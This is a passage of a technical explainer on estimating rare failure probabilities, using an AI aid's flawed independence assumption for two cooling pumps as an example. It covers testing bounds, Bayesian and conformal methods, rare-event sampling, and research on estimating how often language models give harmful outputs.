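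The two NASA researchers then ruled out the likely workarounds. One is to fix each bug as testing reveals it, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend the curve. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

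The other escape route is redundancy, which is how the aid got its number. Write A and B for failures of the two pumps. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)]

Roughly 3,000 failure-free starts of each pump, tested separately, would put both failure probabilities below one in 1,000 and their product below one in a million. The term in brackets is the effect of shared causes, which is zero if the pumps fail independently. Assuming independence therefore replaces 3 million system tests with 6,000 pump starts. But to check that assumption well enough, the plant would have to show that joint failures are rarer than about one in a million, which again takes 3 million system tests.

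A feasible test of independence can miss a large error. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate a three-version system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. If a shared cause stopped both pumps once in 10,000 demands, the 500 tests would miss it 95% of the time, and the aid's figure would be about 100 times too low.

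Butler and Finelli accept that physical hardware faults are independent if the parts have separate power supplies and are well isolated from each other. They call this assumption reasonable but not testable. The two pumps share a power supply, so they don't qualify. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption for design errors, citing an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

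Littlewood and Strigini considered a wider range of evidence in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that they examined testing, reliability growth, redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that each ran into limits as requirements became stricter. Combining these kinds of evidence allowed stronger claims, but the claims still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

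They never set a fixed numerical limit, although later writers often credited them with one at about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The smallest failure probability an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. For example, the software-based primary protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B needed a failure probability no worse than one in 1,000, because other protections stood behind it. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) point out in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, a letter answering two critics of such tests, that statistical testing did eventually demonstrate this figure. The zero-failure formula requires about 3,000 tests without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%.

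The smallest probability that testing can support also depends on how fast the tests run. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day in service but takes only a tenth of a second to test, testing it against even the one-in-a-billion requirement could take an expected 1.3 years. Cheap computing has since made very long runs on emulators feasible for software. But Littlewood and Strigini say that doubts then shift to the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether each result was correct. An oracle that misses one kind of failure will miss it in all 3 million tests. A real pump can't be tested faster this way, although simulation methods that steer towards failures can reach lower probabilities than plain sampling.

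### Conservative Bayesian inference

An engineer usually has evidence about a system beyond its test record, such as how similar designs have performed. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that evidence without requiring a complete prior. The engineer states only what they can defend, for example "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most one in a million". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim under test.

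Let ε be the level in the prior statement and θ the confidence in it. Zhao and colleagues proved a theorem for claims that the failure probability is below some limit p, where p is above ε. After n tests without failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst prior places probability θ on ε itself, the highest failure probability the statement allows, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where passing every test is the weakest evidence against it. With ε at one in a million and θ at 90%, the 500 passes give 93.7% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. They give only 90.04% confidence that it is below one in 100,000, barely more than the engineer's initial 90%.

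Solving the formula for n gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence:

| Claim | Zero-failure bound | Conservative Bayes, 90% sure beforehand | Conservative Bayes, 10% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 | 5,100 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 83,000 | 570,000 |
| Below 2 in a million | 1.5 million | 750,000 | 5.1 million |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | no number is enough | no number is enough |

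Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed to support a modest claim, as Zhao and colleagues found for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes deaths no more often than human drivers, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method needs 69 million if the assessor was already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor was 10% sure.

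The last row is less encouraging. If the engineer's claim is wrong, the true failure probability could still be just above one in a million, and no number of clean tests could distinguish that from the claim. The tests can therefore raise confidence in weaker limits than the one the engineer already believed in, but they can't raise confidence in that limit or support a lower one.

The most conservative prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another, so Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing it. An engineer comparing the cost of a third pump with the expected loss needs the average failure probability, and an earlier theorem that they cite covers this case. With the same 90% belief in the aid's figure and 500 passes, the worst-case average is about 80 in a million, because the remaining 10% of belief could be in values near one in 500. The engineer would therefore have to plan for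 an average 80 times the aid's figure.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the testing required can depend on a convenient choice of prior. In one example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to a failure probability per demand below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior with those same probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 demands without failure.

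Unlike a pump, software may contain no dangerous faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development is evidence that software is perfect in this sense, not evidence of any particular small failure rate. If an assessor includes a probability that the software is perfect, a long record without failures pushes the worst-case forecast of failure-free operation towards certainty, but a single failure removes this benefit completely.

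Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers the 1993 papers. It makes the step from tests to conclusion trustworthy and separates what the tests contributed from what the assessor already believed. But Salako and Muhammad concede that for ultra-high reliability, the statement of prior belief will strongly influence the result, and somebody still has to justify that statement.

### What calibration scores miss near zero

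Good calibration results for the aid can't make up for the missing tests, and the reasons differ from score to score.

**Calibration error** depends on counting failures in bins of predictions. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, the lowest bin runs from 0 to 10%, so predictions of one in a million and one in 20 are averaged together. A much narrower bin would separate them but would contain no failures. A tester needs 10 million predictions of one in a million, with known outcomes, to expect even ten failures.

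Calibration error can also be lower for the less useful forecast. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster who gives 10% each to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others has a calibration error of about 0.01.

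**The Brier score** rewards telling cases apart, but rare events carry hardly any weight in it. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. Lower scores are better. Someone who always states the correct base rate b scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 on the 50% questions and 0.0475 on the 5% questions. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows only the base rate for the rest, and so averages (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. The other knows only the base rate for the 5% questions but scores 0.15 on the 50% questions, and so averages (0.15 + 0.0475)/2, or about 0.1. The second forecaster gets the better score despite having no insight into which rare events will happen.

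The effect is far stronger at one in a million, where even perfect foresight would improve the score by only 0.000001. An aid that gives a probability of one in a million when the true probability is one in 1,000 is penalized no more on average than one that gives 50% when the true probability is 50.1%.

**The log score** is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is easier to follow as a penalty, with the sign reversed. If the system fails, an aid that stated one in a million has a penalty of 13.8, and a rival that stated one in 1,000 has a penalty of 6.9. An aid that stated zero has an infinite penalty. The score therefore penalizes a false near-zero, but only once a failure occurs. Over 500 passes, the one-in-a-million aid collects a total penalty of 0.0005 and the rival 0.5. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the rival is right but still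 has a 61% chance of scoring worse over 500 tests, because that is the chance that all of them pass.

Errors in the records cause a further problem. Paleka and colleagues show that if some outcomes are wrongly labelled, a forecaster can get a better log score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by stating the true ones. Suppose 1% of test reports are wrong, in either direction. A system that fails once in a million tests will appear to fail in about 1% of them, and the log score will favour an aid that gives a probability of 1%, which is about 10,000 times too high.

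**Temperature scaling** is a method for correcting stated probabilities, but it can make a tiny one much less accurate. It raises the odds of each stated probability, c/(1 − c), to the power 1/T. A developer picks the single number T that gives the best results on a set of ordinary cases. With T = 2, a small probability becomes roughly its square root, so one in a million becomes about one in 1,000, even if no case in the developer's data was near either value.

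The fitted value of T can depend heavily on the choice of cases. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, fitted T for the model Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of questions and got 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on questions built around common misconceptions. The first value would turn the pumps' one-in-a-million probability into 0.65 in a million, and the second would turn it into about 18%. Nobody should use either value for pumps, because Shen's confidences concerned answers to multiple-choice questions. But a developer who fits T on everyday cases and applies it to a tiny probability is extrapolating in the same way. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead, would assign exactly zero to the lowest step if that step contained no failures.

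### Conformal prediction and its floor

Conformal prediction uses past cases to put a range or a set of possible answers around each prediction, with a guaranteed limit on how often the truth falls outside. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. In the split version, the developer trains the model on one part of the data and uses another part, the calibration set, to determine how large the ranges or sets must be.

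Suppose the engineer wants an upper limit on how long the cooling system takes to reach full flow, and the plant recorded this time in all 500 tests. Each time is a score, with larger values meaning more unusual. In general there are n scores and a target error level α. The method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as its limit the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

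The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the next start resembles the recorded ones, its time is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking (leaving ties aside). The time is within the limit if its position is at most k. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. For α = 5% and 500 tests, k is 476, so the limit is the 476th shortest time.

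The same argument shows how small α can be. The next start will be the longest of all n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). Any limit taken from the recorded times is at most the longest of them, so the next start will exceed it with probability at least 1/(n + 1). For a smaller α, the formula gives k = n + 1, but only n times were recorded, so the method has to set the limit at infinity. An infinite limit keeps the guarantee but is useless to the engineer because it accepts every possible outcome.

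A cleverer rule, such as "twice the longest time so far", doesn't get around this. If the possible times are spaced far enough apart (for this rule, each more than double the one before), every new record will exceed the limit, and new records still occur with probability close to 1/(n + 1). Lowering the error level requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which conformal prediction is designed to avoid.

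For 500 tests, the floor is 1/501, or about 0.2%. An error level of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases. This is about a third of the number required by the zero-failure bound, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, while the zero-failure bound adds 95% confidence about the particular test record. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, notes that conformal guarantees also average over inputs, so they don't limit the error for any one kind of case.

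### Certificates for deferring to a human

Some systems answer on their own when they are confident and otherwise pass the case to a person. A certificate for such a system limits how often the answers it gives on its own are wrong. Calibration alone can't provide that limit. Mohandas gives the example of a model that is wrong 10% of the time and equally confident in every answer. It may be perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold accepts either all its answers or none, so if any are accepted, 10% of them are wrong.

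Shen's procedure uses a set of questions with known answers. For a given confidence threshold, it counts the answers above the threshold, n, and the wrong ones among them, k. The Clopper-Pearson limit is the largest error rate at which there would be at least a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers. When k is zero, this limit equals the zero-failure bound. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one would bias the result, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of thresholds tried.

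Shen tested 11 small models on the science and misconception questions, with 200 calibration questions for each set. Of the 22 combinations of model and question set, only three were certified as having an error rate below 20%, and none below 10%. This was partly because the calibration sets were small. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was wrong on only 8.1% of the science questions that it answered on its own in the later test, but it was not certified below 10%. Even 200 correct answers out of 200 would support only a claim of "below 1.5%", or "below 3%" if the threshold were chosen from 20 candidates.

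The number of test answers needed also depends on the type of bound. Mohandas checks a model's answers one at a time with a bound that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. After 500 answers without an error, this bound limits the failure rate to about 7.7%, compared with 0.6% for the zero-failure bound. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so reaching one in a million would take almost 4 trillion answers.

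A more basic difficulty with a deferral certificate for the cooling system is that somebody has to mark each calibration answer right or wrong, because the certificate limits how often the aid is wrong. An engineer can do that for "which valve feeds pump 2?" but not for "the system fails once in a million demands". A certificate based on the questions an engineer can check would be weak evidence about the aid's tiny probabilities.

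All these methods assume that future cases resemble the test cases. The zero-failure bound and the certificates need independent trials with a constant failure rate, while conformal prediction needs only that the order of the cases makes no difference. Littlewood and Strigini think independence and a constant rate are reasonable assumptions for reactor protection systems, where demands may come a year apart. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to the misconception questions, all five models tested broke the 20% error limit, by up to 31 percentage points. The cooling system's 500 tests may also be unlike real demands if operators scheduled them in advance and ran them on normal power, because a real demand could come during a blackout.

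## Estimating failures too rare to observe by sampling

The plant can't run 3 million tests on the real cooling system, but an engineer can run a computer simulation of it as often as the budget allows and steer the simulation towards failure. Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for this. Multilevel splitting approaches a failure in stages. Extreme value methods extend the trend among the worst cases seen so far, without any steering. A developer can use all three on software too, to estimate how often an AI aid itself gives a rare harmful answer.

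A simulation contains only what its builders put in it. If they left out a valve that both pumps share, no sampling method will reveal failures caused by that valve sticking.

### Importance sampling

The engineer draws N simulated runs from a distribution q, called the proposal, under which failures are common, instead of from the realistic distribution p. Each failure then gets a weight, which is the probability of that run under p divided by its probability under q:

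estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if run xᵢ failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

Suppose the simulated pumps fail independently, each once in 1,000 demands. With plain sampling, both would fail in about one run in a million. The engineer instead sets each pump to fail half the time. Both now fail in a quarter of the runs, and each of those runs has a weight of (1/1,000 × 1/1,000)/(1/2 × 1/2), or 4 in a million. A quarter of that is one in a million, the correct probability. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 330 million runs to get the same standard error.

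The method can go badly wrong if the proposal neglects one way of failing. If the simulation also includes a shared fault that stops both pumps once in 10,000 demands, the true failure probability rises to about 101 in a million. Suppose the engineer raises the two pump failure rates as before but leaves the shared fault at its real rate. About 97% of batches of 1,000 runs will give an estimate of a few in a million. The rest will include a run in which the shared fault struck two otherwise healthy pumps. That single run has a weight of about 4, which pushes the estimate to around 4,000 in a million. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is nearly always far too low and occasionally 40 times too high.

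Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They show that the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is

(1 − r + D)/(rN)

where r is the share of proposal runs that fail and D, a chi-square divergence, measures how unevenly the proposal covers the different ways of failing. The engineer can read r off the simulation. D is much harder to check, because the neglected failures that make it large are the ones that seldom turn up. In most of the bad batches above, every observed failure has exactly the same weight, so the sample looks perfect.

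### Multilevel splitting

Splitting needs a score s that rises as a run gets closer to failure, such as the highest temperature that the plant reaches in a simulated loss of cooling. The engineer sets a series of rising levels, L₁ to L_K, of which the last is the failure itself. Then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

Each factor is large enough to estimate by ordinary sampling. Suppose there are six levels and one run in ten passes each. The engineer starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 of them reach the first level, which gives a factor of 0.1. The engineer drops the other 900, makes ten copies of each survivor and continues them with fresh random events so that they diverge. About 100 of these reach the second level. After six rounds, the product of the factors is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from 6,000 partial runs. Plain sampling with 6,000 full runs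 would have a 0.6% chance of producing at least one failure.

If the copies behave independently, the standard error in this example is about 23%. But errors in the same direction compound when the shares are multiplied. If each estimated share is 0.08 when it should be 0.1, the product is 0.26 in a million, about four times too low. This can happen when copies stay too similar to their parents or when the score poorly predicts what comes next. If no run reaches the next level, the estimate is zero.

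The two pumps make a splitting problem with two levels. At the first level pump A fails, and at the second pump B fails as well, so the probability that both fail is P(A) × P(B | A). The AI aid used P(B) in place of P(B | A). A splitting analysis would start from simulated plants where pump A has already failed, for whatever reason, and count how often pump B fails too.

### Extrapolating from the tail

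Conformal prediction could set no limit beyond the longest start time in the 500 tests without an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Extreme value theory supplies one. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. For the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the chance of exceeding x is close to a straight line when x is large:

log P(X > x) ≈ ax + b, with a negative

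Suppose 50 of the 500 starts took more than 20 seconds and five took more than 22. The share falls tenfold over those two seconds, and if the line continues at that rate, the chance of a start taking more than 30 seconds is one in a million. The slowest of 500 starts is roughly a one-in-500 event, so the forecast is for an event about 2,000 times rarer than the slowest start observed. A power law through the same two points gives 5.6 in a million, and the tests can't show which curve is right. Both curves also leave out failures that aren't extreme cases of a slow start, such as a blackout, during which the water might never come.

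### The 2024 benchmark for language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem the form that later work on language models started from. A computer generates a random string x from a specified distribution, and the model M picks the token with the highest score as the next one. The task is to estimate the probability that this token is a particular target t:

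P(M(x) = t)

The target stands in for an undesired output. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of strings. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion strings from each distribution. They then chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

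Two of their four methods are forms of importance sampling that look for strings likely to produce the target. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), instead records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its output, for 65,536 ordinary strings. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which yields 4.3 billion artificial records. This is much the same shortcut as multiplying the pump failure rates. It works if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

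Importance sampling scored best, QLD came next, and both beat plain sampling. The ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton treated estimates of zero, though. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, in which p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio p/p̂, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss whether the true probability is one in a billion or one in 100,000. But the loss is undefined when the estimate is zero, as many were. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which were known in their tests but would not be in a real application.

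### Splitting inside a model, and a score for zeros

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to this benchmark with a splitting method and a new scoring rule. Splitting is awkward for text, because nobody can nudge a word slightly closer to a failure. They apply it to the activations instead, which are continuous:

1. Record the activations for 65,536 random strings, rescale them so that they spread about equally in all directions, and choose a heavy-tailed distribution to describe them.
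2. Start with 2,000 recorded activations. The score of each is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so at zero or above the model would output the target.
3. Set the next level so that the top 40% pass. Drop the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in 900 small random steps that follow the chosen distribution, and reject any step that falls below the level.
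5. Repeat from step 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed.

For a probability of one in a billion, this takes about 23 levels.

Their scoring rule, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, adds up a cost along the way from the truth to the estimate:

loss = ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also multiply the loss by p^(α−2), so that the same relative error costs about the same at every rarity. With ε small enough to ignore, the penalties for a tenfold error are:

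| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (same as Itakura–Saito) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 |

For an audit of catastrophic risks, they suggest an α between 3 and 6. The penalty for an estimate of zero is finite but depends on ε. With α = 2 and the ε they used, the penalty is about 3,000 if the true probability is one in a billion. The tester is therefore choosing how heavily to penalize an estimate of zero, and should disclose that choice.

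The choice of α can change which estimator is best. For example, one estimator might be ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half, while another is always ten times too high. At α = 1.5, their average penalties are equal. At α = 2, the first has an average penalty of 4.05 and the second only 1.40, because overestimates are penalized less than underestimates.

Something similar happened in the experiments. The splitting estimates centred closer to the truth, while QLD leaned high. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

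| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,020 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,550 | 857 |

Importance sampling, the best method in 2024, did worst under both settings because its frequent zeros now counted against it. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its results. A regulator worried about missed failures might reasonably prefer QLD, although it is less accurate overall. QLD is also 300 to 400 times faster than their splitting method.

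The splitting method's worst errors seem to come from the distribution chosen in its first step. Parulekar and Liu tested distributions with lighter and heavier tails on strings of hexadecimal characters, the hardest case. With a normal distribution, 92% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with none of 12 with the heaviest tails. Repeating the calculation would not have revealed these errors, because five runs for the same target gave nearly the same answer, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error.

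Even the reference probabilities are uncertain for events this rare. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest occurrences, their method no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5, though it kept an advantage on the rarer targets that remained.

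### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

A developer may have a few hundred test queries but expect millions once the model is in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to estimate risk at the larger scale from the smaller sample. Each query has its own probability P of producing a harmful output each time someone asks it. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest P, so the researchers forecast how high the largest P will get as the number of queries grows.

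They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), and assume a Gumbel tail. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to a larger n. In a simplified example with two points, suppose one query in 100 has a P of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a P of at least 10⁻⁴. As n grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce a harmful output about 1.7% of the time. If P at the second point had been half as high, at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the forecast would have been 0.6%.

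Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. As a baseline, they also fitted a lognormal model to all the test queries, including the harmless majority, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

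The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. So the method is usually roughly right but sometimes misses by a factor of thousands. Jones and colleagues warn that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. In an experiment on choosing between two query generators, their forecasts were also slightly too high, and the error grew the further ahead they forecast.

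These forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold if users adapted their queries to the model. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries, because that is only a little farther along a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, a thousand times larger than any they tested.

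### Later tests on newer models

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for such work and describes the field as still at an early stage. Several groups have since moved from single tokens to whole responses, where the query is fixed and the randomness comes from the model's sampling.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied five open models, including Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B. They first took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful queries, and Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. They then used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful outputs more often. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain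 sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimate. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of five in a trillion for one query to Phi-4. They then had another model reword the query 25 times without trying to get round the safeguards, and the highest estimate among these versions was 1.5 in 1,000. Their check used only 10,000 samples, too few to confirm the lower figure. Another AI model judged which outputs were harmful, and if the true rate is tiny, its false alarms could outnumber the real cases, just as wrong test reports could for the pumps.

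They also used estimates from 30% of the reworded queries to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts matched well. The second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first, so this is almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that extrapolate as far as those of Jones and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, by choosing events whose true probabilities they could calculate. Their main event is that a given token appears somewhere in the output. At each position before the token has appeared, they record the probability the model gives it, then add up these probabilities for the whole output. The average of these sums over many outputs gives the probability of the event, even if the token never appears in any of them. A developer can use this method directly when the undesired output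 is a single token.

Their own method trains a copy of the model as the proposal and penalizes it for straying too far from the original. They measure the absolute error in powers of ten, |log₁₀(p̂/p)|, and report its 95th percentile over repeated estimates. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, which is stricter than Parulekar and Liu's treatment. For ten events in GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples kept 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. Plain sampling would have needed 92 million. With training included, the reduction was still more than 800-fold. It was smaller on the larger Gemma-2, and far smaller for events that required three tokens in any order. For some of the more common combinations, training the proposal took more computation than it saved.

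Splitting also works on whole responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) stop the model at checkpoints and group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in a harmful output. They copy responses in sparse groups, drop some in crowded ones and adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that turn out harmful. It is unbiased for any grouping, but its usefulness depends heavily on which grouping they choose. For an output with a probability of about 12 in a million in a very small story-writing model, random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Groups based on the model's activations reduced this to 3%. Even with these groups, the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and the error in a typical run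 was larger than the probability being estimated.

Liu and colleagues also ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B, but the harmful outputs they report for it had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. Tests on larger models mostly involve less rare events like these, because checking an estimate requires knowing the true probability. The evidence for accuracy near one in a billion comes from small models and artificial events.

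### What to report with the estimate

**The input distribution** determines what a failure probability means. Wu and Hilton's probabilities apply to random strings, and Angell and colleagues' apply to one wording of one query, so neither is a failure rate per user. For the pumps, the engineer should say whether the simulated demands include blackouts and which shared faults the simulation includes. The probability also depends on how failure is defined. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a harmful output and reused the old samples, importance sampling gave estimates about 60% too low because its proposal distribution had targeted the narrower definition. The estimates from their own method stayed within a few percent with the best groupings.

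**The extrapolation distance** is the gap between the data and the claim. For a tail fit, it is the number of future demands or queries divided by the number tested, and the engineer should report it with the longest extrapolation anyone has checked for that method. For importance sampling or splitting, the engineer should report the number of simulated failures, the spread of their weights, and the rarest event for which anyone has checked the method against a known answer.

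**The direction of likely error** matters because methods with the same score can err in opposite directions. QLD tends to overestimate the failure probability. Importance sampling usually underestimates it when it misses a way of failing, and the lognormal fit was usually too low as well. The Gumbel fit tended to overestimate in tests so far, but a third of its forecasts were too low. Close agreement between repeated runs does not rule out any of these errors.

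**An estimate of zero** may mean only that the search failed. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. No search could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's tiny, nonzero probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. If plain sampling finds no failures, the zero-failure bound still gives an upper limit on their probability. A steered search that finds none gives no such limit by itself, because it may have steered away from the failures. After such a search, the engineer should report "no failures found", the number of samples and the region searched, instead of a probability of zero.

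## Carrying uncertainty about the inputs through the calculation

In the importance sampling example, each simulated pump had a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand. For the real pumps, that rate is an estimate from limited records, and the true rate could easily be 1 in 300 or 1 in 5,000. Nuclear analysts therefore repeat the calculation with many plausible rates and report the spread of the answers along with their average. Doing this for the pumps puts a range around the AI aid's figure and also raises the average from one in a million to about seven in a million, even though the fault tree and each pump's average failure rate stay the same.

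### Lognormal distributions and error factors

A common choice for an uncertain failure rate is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a normal bell curve. It rules out negative rates, and it suits uncertainty that people express as a factor, such as "right to within a factor of ten". Analysts often state its width as an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

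error factor = exp(1.645 × σ)

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The 1.645 is there because the 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle.

Suppose an analyst gives each pump a mean failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and an error factor of 10. Then σ is ln 10 divided by 1.645, or 1.40, and the mean is 2.66 times the median. The median is therefore about 0.38 in 1,000, and the 90% range runs from 0.038 to 3.8 in 1,000. The mean lies at the 76th percentile because a small chance of a very high failure probability raises the mean but hardly affects the median.

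For important inputs, Drouin and colleagues accept two ways of getting such a distribution. Analysts can update a prior with failure records, or use expert judgement where there are too few records. A new plant has no records of its own, so its analysts may have to start from data on similar equipment elsewhere.

### Drawing, recalculating and averaging

Monte Carlo propagation carries the distributions through the fault tree:

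1. Draw one value at random from each input's distribution.
2. Calculate the probability of the top event from those values.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the mean of the results, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% range.

In the first step, the analyst draws a single failure probability for both pumps instead of a separate one for each, because the pumps are of the same type and the 1 in 1,000 for each comes from the same data. If those data make the type look more reliable than it is, both estimates are too low. PRA analysts call this dependence between estimates the state-of-knowledge correlation.

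A simpler case shows why this raises the average. Suppose the true rate is either 0.2 or 1.8 in 1,000, with equal chances, so that its mean is 1 in 1,000. If both pumps have the lower rate, they fail together 0.04 times in a million. If both have the higher rate, they do so 3.24 times in a million. The average is 1.64 in a million. Two separate draws would sometimes pair a good pump with a bad one, and the average over all four combinations would be exactly one in a million. In general, if X is the uncertain rate,

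mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

An analyst who multiplies the two means leaves out the variance.

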